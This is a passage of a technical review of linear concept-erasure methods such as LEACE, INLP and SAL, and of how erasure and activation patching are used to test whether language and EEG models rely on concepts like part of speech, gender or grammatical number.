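Of the 1.36, 1 comes from Z and the other 0.36 is noise in x₁ that x₂ can't predict. LEACE removes this noise too, because its only input is the activation and it can't separate the noise from the concept. Even the smallest affine erasure can therefore remove variation unrelated to the label.

An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, as LEACE does in the example when it changes (0, 1) to (0.8, 1). When LEACE was first applied at every layer of a language model, activations at some layers grew until the computation failed. SAL never caused this, because an orthogonal projection can't lengthen a vector. The remedy was to mix the LEACE and SAL matrices whenever the LEACE matrix would increase the total variance, in the proportion that keeps the variance unchanged. The mixture still erases the concept because both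 matrices map c to zero, so any weighted average of them does too.

### Other labels and other constraints

The derivation also holds when Z is a number, such as a birth year, and the same formula makes Z's covariance with every coordinate zero. The guarantee is narrower than for a class, however, because it covers only squared error. No linear regression can predict Z with lower squared error than a constant, but a regression that minimises some other loss might still predict Z better than a constant by that measure.

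Erasing a many-dimensional concept can also destroy the activation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* treats an entire second set of vectors as the concept. In one of its constructed examples, the covariance matrix between the two sets is invertible, so only the zero matrix satisfies the condition, and the edit erases everything. Some of the covariances in this example are small, but exact LEACE removes any direction with nonzero covariance.

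A researcher who knows the true label of each input can make a smaller edit. *LEACE* and EleutherAI's post derive this oracle version, which regresses the activation on the label and keeps the residual:

x′ = x − Cov(x, Z)·Var(Z)⁻¹·(Z − E[Z])

For two balanced classes, the formula moves every activation towards the other class by half the difference between the class means. In the example above, it subtracts (1, 0) when Z is 1 and adds it when Z is −1. The mean squared change is 1 instead of 1.36, because the edit no longer changes the noise.

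The oracle version of LEACE uses the label to compute its edit, so it can write the label into the activation. Suppose a coordinate takes only whole-number values, and the means of two balanced classes differ by 0.1. The oracle edit lowers one class by 0.05 and raises the other by 0.05, so the decimals then identify every label. A nonlinear probe can exploit this, though a linear one can't. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that deep networks trained from scratch on such activations often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the originals. It considers the oracle version most useful for a frozen model, which can't adapt to these traces. Ordinary LEACE computes its output from the activation alone, so it can't add information about the label.

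Erasing one concept may also weaken others that covary with it. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) use this effect to measure how much two concepts overlap. They erase the first concept with LEACE, then calculate the proportional drop in a probe's advantage over a constant guess when it predicts the second.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tries to limit this damage. Its method, SPLINCE, keeps the condition Pc = 0 and adds a second one, P·Cov(x, Y) = Cov(x, Y), where Y is a task label to protect. Suppose Y has a covariance of 0.5 with both x₁ and x₂ in the two-coordinate example. LEACE would reduce the first covariance to 0.4. SPLINCE's two conditions force the edit (x₁, x₂) → (x₂, x₂), which keeps both covariances at 0.5 and has a mean squared change of 1.4, only slightly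 more than LEACE's 1.36. The method has no solution if Cov(x, Y) is parallel to c, because P would have to remove and preserve the same direction.

All these edits equalise class means over the whole dataset, and the means may still differ within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies from which no linear classifier can predict gender overall, although one can do so among the nurses. He and colleagues prove that fixing this has a price. Suppose the two classes of Z have equal means within each value of a two-valued task label. Their overall means then differ by

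(π₁ − π₀) × (difference in means between the two task labels)

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of each class of Z that have the first task label. If Z is associated with the task, π₁ and π₀ differ, so the overall means can be equal only if the activations carry no linear information about the task. He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the means within each task label and gives up the overall guarantee. For an experiment on a network, the choice between the two depends on whether the concept's association with the task is part of what the researcher wants to remove.

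### Erasure on new data

The theorem holds exactly for the distribution that supplies c, S and μ. In practice a researcher estimates these from a sample, and the guarantee then covers that sample but not necessarily other data, as He and colleagues note. If ĉ is the estimate of c, the fitted edit satisfies Pĉ = 0. On new data the covariance after the edit is Pc = P(c − ĉ), so some of the sampling error remains, and a newly trained probe can use it.

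This error can be large in high dimensions because it adds up across coordinates. With n rows split evenly between two classes, the squared error in the estimated difference in means is about 4/n of the within-class variance on each coordinate. Over 1,024 coordinates of equal variance, the total squared error is about 41 times the within-class variance of one coordinate with 100 rows, and about 0.5 times with 8,000 rows.

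In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) use a small experiment to show how much of a concept can remain after LEACE. They instructed three language models to display a trait, such as sycophancy or humour, or its opposite, and recorded the activations, which had between 1,536 and 4,096 dimensions. For each of seven traits, they fitted an eraser to 120 rows, trained a fresh probe on another 40 and tested it on the last 40, rotating the rows through these roles. The scores below are averages over models and traits. The last column gives the squared change in the activations as a share of their total variation around the mean.

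| Edit | Directions removed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.893 | 0.928 | 0 |
| Random direction | 1 | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.021 |
| INLP | 1 | 0.829 | 0.895 | 0.079 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.663 | 0.730 | 0.079 |
| INLP | 20 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.551 |
| Random directions | 20 | 0.891 | 0.927 | 0.439 |

LEACE removed about as much linear information as 20 rounds of INLP, with an edit one seventh the size. But a fresh probe still scored 0.663, well above the 0.5 that the theorem guarantees for the fitting data. If a network's output stayed the same after this edit, the network might be using the part of the concept that the edit missed.

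The shortage of rows affects the score s as well as the means. With more dimensions than rows, an unregularised least-squares probe can usually reproduce every training label exactly. On the training rows, s then equals the label, apart from a constant, and LEACE makes the same edit as the oracle version. On a new row, s is an overfitted probe's prediction, so on average the edit moves the two classes only part of the way together. Regularising the estimate of S reduces the overfitting. It makes the edit slightly larger than necessary on the training rows, but the erasure still holds there because the formula maps ĉ to zero for any invertible covariance matrix.

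Language models can supply far more data when the concept is a property of individual tokens. In its part-of-speech experiments, *LEACE* fitted the edit to about 4.2 million tokens per model. By the estimate above, at a width of 4,096, the total error for a balanced concept would be about 0.004 times the variance of one coordinate if the tokens were independent. For a concept present in 1% of tokens, it would be about 0.1 times that variance, because the error depends mostly on the number of examples in the smaller class.

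## The case for erasing the concept and watching the model's behaviour

If deleting one direction leaves a network's output unchanged, the network may still have used the concept along another direction. Linear erasure removes the concept from every direction at once. If the output then stays the same on inputs where the concept varied, the network did not need the concept's linear information at that point in the network. If the output worsens more than it does under a comparable edit unrelated to the concept, the network did need that information.

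Elazar and colleagues say that the edit should be complete and selective. A complete edit removes every trace of the concept. If some of it remains, the model may still be using it, so an unchanged output proves little. A selective edit removes nothing else, which matters because losing other information could also change the output. LEACE guarantees completeness against linear probes on the data used to fit it, but it doesn't guarantee selectivity, even though it makes the smallest possible edit.

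The restriction to linear information matters because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. A hidden unit first computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and after erasure that sum has the same average for every class. The unit then applies a nonlinear function, which can still respond to the concept if, for example, the sum is more spread out for nouns than for verbs. *LEACE* therefore puts a condition on its claim that a network can't use a concept hidden from a family of classifiers. The family must be expressive enough relative to the network.

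The argument is strongest when everything after the edit is linear. In one experiment, *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's final vectors for short biographies. A logistic regression then predicted each person's profession from those vectors. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The classifier's scores had therefore depended on gender, though most of its accuracy had not. Some of the gap may have remained because erasure equalises the mean vectors for women and men overall but not within each profession. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158, but this is little evidence about what the original classifier used, because refitting produces a different classifier.

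### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT with a method they call *amnesic probing*. They used INLP to remove each of six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's final activations, which the model then turns into word predictions, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

They used two controls. The first deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. The second tested selectivity by restoring the property. They attached a 32-number vector representing the true label to each edited activation, then retrained the prediction step. If accuracy returned, the label was enough to make up for what the edit had removed. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent, which was about 94% before any edit.

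| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | After random removal | After INLP | After INLP, with the label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (e.g. subject) | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
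| End of phrase | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Deleting 264 random directions lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while deleting the 264 that INLP chose lowered it by 32.2. The evidence for grammatical role is much weaker, although erasing it lowered accuracy the most. INLP removed nearly the whole activation, and removing as many random directions lowered accuracy almost as much, so only about five points can be attributed to grammatical role.

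When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, INLP removed a total of 820 directions for grammatical role, more than the activation has dimensions. Accuracy fell to 4.7% in both the removal and the control, so the control couldn't be used to tell whether the model failed because it lost grammatical role or because it lost everything in the activation.

The last column supports selectivity less firmly than it seems to. Some scores exceed the original 94% because the prediction step gained extra training and a helpful label. Adding the labels to unedited activations and retraining also raised accuracy by three to four points. Retraining might also repair some of the damage without the label's help. Retraining on the edited activations without the labels would show how much of the recovery the label explains.

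The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence that it had lost part of speech in particular. With the target word hidden and coarse part of speech removed, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions. Random removal left these accuracies at 83.5% and 72.9%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT had started to put content words where function words belonged. In the examples that Elazar and colleagues inspected, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. General damage could lower accuracy by the same amount but would be less likely to produce this pattern.

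Even so, Elazar and colleagues warn against drawing strong causal conclusions. INLP's probes can rely on anything that correlates with the label, such as a word's position in the sentence, and the edit then removes that too. The same warning applies to LEACE, which removes whatever covaries with the label.

### The same test with LEACE

*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, editing one layer at a time and leaving the words visible to the model. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360. LEACE changed BERT's accuracy and loss only mildly until layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. *LEACE* concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

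In an earlier experiment, Elazar and colleagues also edited single layers with INLP, but they subtracted the effect of removing the same number of random directions. For coarse part of speech with the words visible, they too found the largest effect at layer 11, where the drop from INLP was 41 points larger than the control's. The experiments differed in their tags and other details, so this isn't a strict replication, but it suggests that the peak at layer 6 came mostly from the size of the edit.

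Linear probes for part of speech do best at earlier layers, so a concept isn't necessarily easiest to read where removing it matters most. A researcher who erases only at the layer with the best probe could miss the main effect. However, the small effects before layer 8 don't rule out that the early layers use part of speech, because later layers may recover it after the edit.

The layers where erasure has the largest effect also depend on the task. The claim that BERT uses part of speech at layer 11 is about the task in which it can see the target word. With the word hidden, Elazar and colleagues found the largest effects from erasing coarse part of speech around layer 3 and at layer 12. When BERT can see the word, it mainly has to carry the word's identity through to the output, but when the word is hidden, it has to infer from the context what kind of word belongs there.

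### Erasing the concept at every layer

To keep later layers from restoring a concept, a researcher can erase it at all of them. INLP is too destructive for this, because its collateral damage accumulates until the model produces gibberish. *LEACE* introduces a procedure called *concept scrubbing*, which fits and applies a separate LEACE edit at each layer, in order:

1. Collect the activations that enter the layer and fit LEACE to them.
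2. Apply the edit to those activations.
3. Run the layer on the edited activations to obtain the next layer's input, and return to step 1.

Fitting the edits in sequence, with the earlier ones switched on, means that each edit uses the covariance its layer will actually have. Fitting every edit on the unedited model would be simpler, but the edits can fail when switched on together because each one changes the activations that reach later layers. The next layer may rebuild part of the concept, through nonlinear computation or from neighbouring words, and may represent it in a different direction than in the unedited model. Suppose that a layer's covariance with the concept is (1, 0) in the unedited model and that its two coordinates are uncorrelated. The LEACE edit then deletes the first coordinate. If the earlier edits change the covariance to (0.2, 0.5), deleting the first coordinate leaves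 the 0.5 unchanged, and a linear probe can still read the concept from the second coordinate.

The main drawback is the storage required. Keeping the activations of every token between layers took up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments. Rerunning the model from the beginning for each layer avoids this, but computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

*LEACE* scrubbed part of speech from three of Meta's LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models, using labels from an automatic tagger. It edited the vectors immediately after the normalisation step at the start of each block, so the first operation attention applied to them was linear. The resulting queries, keys and values, from which attention is computed, therefore also had zero covariance with the labels.

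The experiment measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode a byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and each extra bit halves the probability the model gives each byte, on average. The unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency alone. SAL serves as a comparison because it also achieves linear erasure, but with a larger edit than LEACE.

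| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Unigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

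Deleting a random subspace at every layer of LLaMA 7B had no visible effect on its loss, while erasing part of speech with LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte. After the LEACE erasure, the model kept about half of its advantage over the unigram baseline. *LEACE* presents these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

### Reliance or general damage

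LEACE and SAL both remove all the linear information about part of speech, but LEACE added 1.04 bits to LLaMA 7B's loss and SAL added 2.55. Losing that information can't explain the difference. *LEACE* concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. The 1.04 bits aren't a clean measure of its importance either, because LEACE's edits also remove some unrelated variation, and the damage can build up over dozens of layers.

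After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the unigram baseline, which predicts tokens from their frequency alone. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use the topic and the preceding words, and so beat that baseline. Pythia 6.9B instead did 0.91 bits per byte worse, which means it was confidently predicting wrong tokens. On a four-byte token, that gap amounts to giving the right token about a twelfth of the probability that its frequency alone would justify.

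General damage is the obvious explanation, but reliance on part of speech could also contribute. Pythia's training never included activations without part-of-speech information, so it gave the model no cautious fallback, and later layers that depend on the information might produce confident but wrong predictions when it is missing. The loss alone can't distinguish these explanations, but an error analysis like the one for BERT would help. A model that lacked only part of speech should choose words of the wrong type that still fit the topic, whereas a broken model should get both wrong. Without that analysis, the LLaMA results are reasonable evidence of reliance, but the Pythia scores above the baseline are weak evidence of how strong that reliance is.

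*LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts, with measures of behaviour that show whether scrubbing changes a model as expected. Part of speech is a hard case because it is relevant to nearly every word a model predicts.

### What a random control should match

The random control in the scrubbing experiment had the same rank as the concept edit. A random subspace of 17 dimensions contains, on average, 17/d of the variance of a d-dimensional activation. In LLaMA 7B, where d is 4,096, that is 0.4%, so the control shows that the model can tolerate losing 0.4% of the variance in each layer's input. In Pythia 160M, where d is 768, it is 2.2%. Random erasure also harmed this model most, which suggests that the control's effect depends on how much variance it removes.

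As with single directions, a random control of equal rank probably removes too little activation, so part of the gap between 0.69 and 1.73 could reflect the size of the edit. Matching the rank rules out only the number of deleted dimensions as an explanation.

When the eraser deletes a difference in means, fitting it to shuffled labels is a fairer control than deleting a random direction. Suppose the data has 100 uncorrelated coordinates, ten with variance 10 and ninety with variance 0.1. The variance along a uniformly random direction averages 1.09. The difference in means between two groups formed by shuffled labels lies mostly along the ten large coordinates, and the variance in that direction is about 9. Deleting it therefore removes about eight times as much variance as deleting a random direction.

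Shuffled labels lose this advantage with LEACE. LEACE chooses its direction in whitened coordinates, where activations vary equally in every direction, so shuffled labels give a uniformly random direction. With enough data, the expected squared change from the edit is exactly 1/d of the total variance for each dimension removed, which is no more than deleting a random direction would change.

A closer match requires random edits that change the activations by the same mean squared amount as the concept edit. These edits can delete more random directions or favour directions with high variance. Deleting more directions raises the rank of the edit, and the directions with the most variance may carry other information that the network uses, in which case the control overstates the generic damage. Reporting both a rank-matched and a variance-matched control would show whether the conclusion depends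 on the choice of control.

### Erasure as a routine test

Two studies from 2026 show how researchers have adapted the method. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* applied it to three networks pretrained on electroencephalograms, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The networks performed five clinical tasks, including sleep staging and the detection of depression. For each of 63 standard features of such recordings, such as the power in a frequency band, the study asked whether each network used the feature for each task. That makes 945 combinations. It called a feature causal if it met four conditions:

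1. A linear probe could predict the feature from the network's activations, and did so better than probes fitted to shuffled or random targets.
2. Erasing the feature lowered the network's score on held-out data, and the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero.
3. The drop remained significant after a correction for testing 63 features at once.
4. The drop was larger than the one caused by erasing a random subspace.

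Of the 945 combinations, 847 met the first condition and 648 met all four. In the remaining 199 of those 847, the feature was decodable but failed at least one of the erasure tests.

The study describes its eraser as a simplified version of LEACE. It omits the whitening, which makes it close to SAL. It still achieves linear erasure on the fitting data, apart from some very small covariances that it ignores. However, the edit is no longer the smallest possible, and the language-model results suggest that this can greatly inflate an effect.

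The fourth condition offers limited protection. Any effect larger than the random control's counts, however small the difference. The random subspace has as many dimensions as the feature has columns, usually six out of 200. The eraser can't remove more dimensions than that, so the control removes at least as many, but the study did not match the amount of variance removed. It also recorded the effects of erasers fitted to shuffled and random targets, which would have been useful here, but did not use them in the verdict.

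Erasing any one of five features cut the score of one network, LaBraM, from 0.700 to about 0.171 on a task that involves classifying seizure recordings. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.167 on this measure when there are three equally common classes, so the network seems to have broken down. The drop doesn't show that the network uses each of the five features. They may share directions that it needs, or the edits may have pushed its activations out of the range it can handle.

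Overlap between features is a wider problem. Within each family, the study grouped features whose correlation exceeded 0.8 and counted only the strongest in each group. The total effect of each family hardly changed, so near-duplicates did not inflate the totals. But this check doesn't show which feature in a group the network uses.

The significance tests also have weaknesses. The study computed its intervals by resampling individual stretches of recording. Stretches from the same person resemble one another, so the intervals probably understate the variation between people. The study drew only 128 resamples, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/129. If all 63 features enter the correction for multiple testing, none can reach significance unless at least ten have that minimum p-value, so the tests would miss a network's reliance on a single feature.

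In a further check, a simple classifier trained on only the causal features recovered, on average, 79.3% of the networks' advantage over a classifier given random numbers. This shows that the features are informative about the tasks, but it adds little to the evidence that the networks use them, because a classifier given all 63 features, causal or not, performed about as well on most tasks.

In a supplementary experiment on BERT, Billa (2026, *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*) used a stricter control. Billa used LEACE at each of the 12 layers to erase negation, sentiment or entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), and compared this with random erasure matched in energy. Energy normally means the sum of squares, so the random edit presumably removed about as much of the activation as the concept edit did. The main measure was how much closer together the edit brought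 minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in little besides the concept.

At layer 11, erasing negation reduced these distances by 9.9%, sentiment by 6.8% and entailment by 3.1%, while the random edits averaged 0.1%. At layer 3, erasing the same concepts reduced them by 3.2%, 2.6% and 0.1% respectively. Because the edits were matched for energy, their size is unlikely to explain the difference between the erasures and the random edits. However, the distance between two activations is not a measure of behaviour, since an edit that equalises the class means should tend to draw such pairs together whether or not any later computation depends on how they differ.

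Billa also used five tasks to test whether each erasure changed only the behaviour it should. Eight of 11 checks passed, and Billa treats the results as supporting evidence only. One check failed because BERT was already 96.3% accurate at filling in words such as "not", which left little room to detect an effect. In another, which tested entailment between sentences of opposite polarity, erasing negation raised accuracy on average across the deeper layers but cut it from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6. Averaging over layers can therefore hide a dependence at a single layer.

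## The case for changing a concept's value instead of removing it

Erasure can put a network in a state that no real input produces. Suppose one coordinate encodes whether a noun is singular or plural. Its average is −3 for singular nouns and 3 for plural nouns, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the two groups are equally common and this coordinate is uncorrelated with the others, LEACE sets it to 0 for every noun, which is three standard deviations from either group's average.

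Later layers may respond to the 0 in misleading ways. A unit that computes max(0, x − 1) outputs 0 for a typical singular noun, 2 for a typical plural noun and 0 for an erased noun. For this unit, the edit has made every noun singular instead of removing number. Another unit might be active only when x is between −1 and 1, so it would rarely respond to unedited nouns but would respond to every erased one.

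*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in terms of inputs. In the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door", a model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". No English noun lacks grammatical number, so no sentence corresponds to the activation once number has been erased. It is easy, however, to replace "boy" with "boys". On this view, a researcher should write the plural value into the activation and check whether the model now behaves as if the sentence had said "boys".

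Changing a concept's value also leads to a more specific prediction than removing it. If an edit removes the subject's number, the model should choose the right verb about half the time, but a model broken by the edit might do the same. If the edit inserts the opposite number, a model that uses it should choose the wrong verb nearly every time. General damage is unlikely to push accuracy far below 50%.

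### Ways to write in another value

Activation patching has four steps:

1. Choose a base input and a source input that differ in the concept, such as the sentences with "boy" and "boys".
2. Run the model on the source input and store its activation hₛ at one layer and position.
3. Run the model on the base input, replace its activation h at the same place with hₛ, and let the remaining layers finish.
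4. Compare the output with the outputs of the two unedited runs.

For step 4, let D be the model's score for "locks" minus its score for "lock". The size of the effect is then

(D after patching − D for the base) / (D for the source − D for the base)

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it moves the output all the way to the source's.

Replacing the whole activation transfers everything stored at that position, not just grammatical number. To change less, a researcher can swap only the coordinate along a direction v:

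h′ = h + (v·hₛ − v·h)v

If h = (3, 1), hₛ = (−2, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (−2, 1). With several perpendicular directions as the columns of a matrix V, the formula becomes h′ = h + VVᵀ(hₛ − h).

Patching needs pairs of inputs, ideally ones that differ only in the concept. Without such pairs, a researcher can add the difference between the class means, m₁ − m₀, which moves the activation along the same line as LEACE but to the other class's average instead of the middle. AlterRep, which Ravfogel and other colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the probes from INLP but pushes the activation across each probe's decision boundary instead of deleting the direction. Gradient-based methods train a nonlinear probe, then change each entry of the activation by at most a small amount ε so that the probe predicts the new value. These probe-based edits are sure to change a probe's prediction, but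 the edited activation may not resemble that of a real plural noun.

### Probes that follow correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise a different objection to removal in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They argue that a probe trained to find one concept tends to pick up correlated concepts too, so removing what the probe found also damages those concepts.

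Their construction favors the probe. Each activation (p, g) has one coordinate, p, that depends only on a person's profession and another, g, that depends only on gender. The sign of g always gives the right gender label, so a probe doesn't need p. For example, a dataset of four points could have (1, 1) and (−1, 3) in one gender class and (−1, −1) and (1, −3) in the other.

A probe that uses only g has a margin of 1, because the points nearest its decision boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are 1 away from it. On those two points p has the same sign as g, so tilting the probe to (1, 1)/√2 moves them further from the boundary, and all four points end up √2 away. Both probes are 100% accurate, but training that maximises the margin produces the tilted one. Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the other features can separate the classes on the points nearest the clean probe's boundary.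 Under mild conditions, logistic regression also converges to a maximum-margin probe if it runs long enough on separable data.

INLP then deletes the tilted direction, which changes the profession coordinate from p to (p − g)/2. Later rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing of profession and gender. Suppose a classifier predicts profession from the sign of that coordinate. Before the edit, it makes the same prediction for two people with p = 1, one with g = 2 and the other with g = −2. After the edit, their scores are −0.5 and 1.5, so the classifier assigns them different professions because of their gender.

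Kumar and colleagues looked for this effect in RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the label, and then applied INLP. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Its accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the concept and the task label were correlated in the data used to fit INLP. With the same kind of correlation, accuracy fell below 60% on two tweet classification tasks, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race.

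Someone using amnesic probing would have taken these drops as evidence that the classifiers used the concepts. The usual control, removing random directions, wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because it mostly leaves intact the correlated features that INLP deletes.

Stopping INLP early can be worse. In a synthetic task where the concept and the task label agreed on 80% of examples, the classifier did not use the concept before the edit. After about seven rounds of INLP, when the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in the text moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

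### What the criticism leaves of erasure

*Amnesic Probing*, by the researchers behind INLP, had already acknowledged that INLP's probes can follow correlated features. The remaining dispute is over what counts as a successful edit. INLP and RLACE, the adversarial method, aim to stop a linear classifier from predicting the concept. By that standard, an edit fails if it leaves profession intact and profession predicts gender. Kumar and colleagues want an edit to remove only the features that the concept causes. They note that a probe could then still predict the concept from the task features, about as often as the concept and task labels agree.

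When the labels are correlated, no edit can meet both standards. An engineer who wants to keep gender out of a hiring model may reasonably prefer the first. The objection is serious when the goal is to test whether a network uses gender, because a drop in performance might come entirely from lost information about profession.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP and an adversarial method. They did not test LEACE, which appeared a year later, but they conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. In their construction, LEACE seems to avoid part of the problem. If the four points are equally common, the least-squares probe that LEACE uses to read gender is tilted too, with weights (0.5, 0.5). But the class means are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so LEACE changes only the second coordinate, turning (p, g) into (p, −p), and the profession classifier gives the same answers as before.

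Now suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are three times as common as the other two points, so that profession and gender are correlated in the data as a whole. The class means become (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5), and LEACE changes the profession coordinate to 0.75p − 0.25g. The two people in the example get scores of 0.25 and 1.25. Their predicted profession stays the same, but their scores now depend on gender. A genuine correlation between the concepts can therefore still cause damage under LEACE, even though LEACE avoids the damage caused by a tilted probe.

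Kumar and colleagues instead recommend training on pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. Such pairs remove the correlation, and activation patching also needs them. The quality of the pairs limits the result, because if every rewritten sentence about a woman also mentions a different job, gender and job are still correlated.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues compared removal and insertion directly, using BERT and the verb-agreement task above. The target concept was the subject's grammatical number ("boy"), and each edit was meant to leave the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys") unchanged. To judge each edit, they trained separate validation probes on unedited activations, using data in which the two concepts were independent.

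Their *completeness* score measures how close the validation probe's prediction comes to the intended one. Suppose the edit should change a singular subject to plural, and the probe then gives plural a probability q. The completeness is q. For removal, the intended prediction is an even split, and the completeness for a two-valued concept is

1 − 2|q − 0.5|

*Selectivity* measures how little the edit changes the probe's prediction for the other concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. An edit that leaves the activation unchanged has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0.

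The table gives the scores for BERT's last layer from a February 2025 revision of the preprint, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are gradient-based edits that differ in how they search for an edit that changes the probe's prediction.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear insertion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
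| FGSM | nonlinear insertion | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear insertion | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear insertion | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so the gap between the two methods comes from how each one uses the probes. Canby and colleagues attribute the gap to nullifying activations in general, rather than to a flaw in INLP.

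However, the completeness score is stricter for removal than for insertion. An insertion succeeds if it pushes the activation well past the probe's boundary, while a removal has to put every activation on the boundary. Suppose that after an edit the validation probe gives plural a probability of 0.9 for half the sentences and 0.1 for the other half, regardless of the subject's true number. The predictions would contain no information about number, but completeness would be only 0.2. LEACE, which Canby and colleagues did not test, could get a low score in the same way. It makes a linear probe's average score equal for the two classes but doesn't bring the probability for each sentence to 0.5. A low completeness score therefore shows that the edited activations differ from the real ones the probe was trained on, not that the concept is still there. Canby and colleagues suggest that this kind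 of mismatch could explain the poor scores for removal.

They also found that more reliable edits changed BERT's behaviour more. BERT's accuracy was 98.6% before any edit, and most settings of AlterRep brought it close to zero. This is what we would expect if BERT uses the inserted number, and it is hard to explain as general damage. The near-zero accuracy doesn't count against removal, though, because even a perfect removal should only lower accuracy to about 50%.

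The comparison between methods has changed since the preprint. In the February revision, nonlinear insertions were the most reliable edits in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. In the version published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues report that nonlinear edits are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones. They still find that every method trades off completeness against selectivity, and that more complete and reliable edits affect behaviour more. But the abstract no longer lists the large gap between removal and insertion among the main findings, so the figures in the table are weak grounds for ranking removal and insertion in general.

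### Erasure compared with rewritten texts

A validation probe is an indirect test. *LIBERTy* instead compares explanation methods with how a model behaves when its input actually changes. In its disease-detection dataset, a classifier reads a patient's forum post and predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza. A causal model generates the posts. The disease determines the symptoms, and GPT-4o writes a text from the symptoms, an invented persona and an outline. To create a counterfactual, the benchmark changes one symptom and keeps the persona, the outline and every random number the same. GPT-4o then rewrites the post without random sampling. The resulting change in the classifier's predicted probabilities is the reference effect.

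LEACE estimates the same effect by erasing the symptom from the classifier's averaged token activations and measuring the change in the prediction. Matching, the best method in the benchmark, finds the three real posts that are most similar to the original but have the other value of the symptom. It then compares the classifier's predictions for those posts with its prediction for the original, without editing any activations.

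Error distance measures how far an estimate is from the reference effect, so lower is better. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two possible changes to the same post, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Classifier | Error, LEACE | Error, matching | Order, LEACE | Order, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
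| T5 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

LEACE did no better than chance at ordering effects on individual posts. Matching was clearly better on all three classifiers, though it had some advantage on the first because it measured similarity with another DeBERTa model trained on the same task. LEACE did better at ranking symptoms by overall importance than at ordering individual effects, with an average ranking score of 0.62 against 0.86 for matching. For DeBERTa, LEACE's top three included two of the three most important symptoms, dizziness and sensitivity to light.

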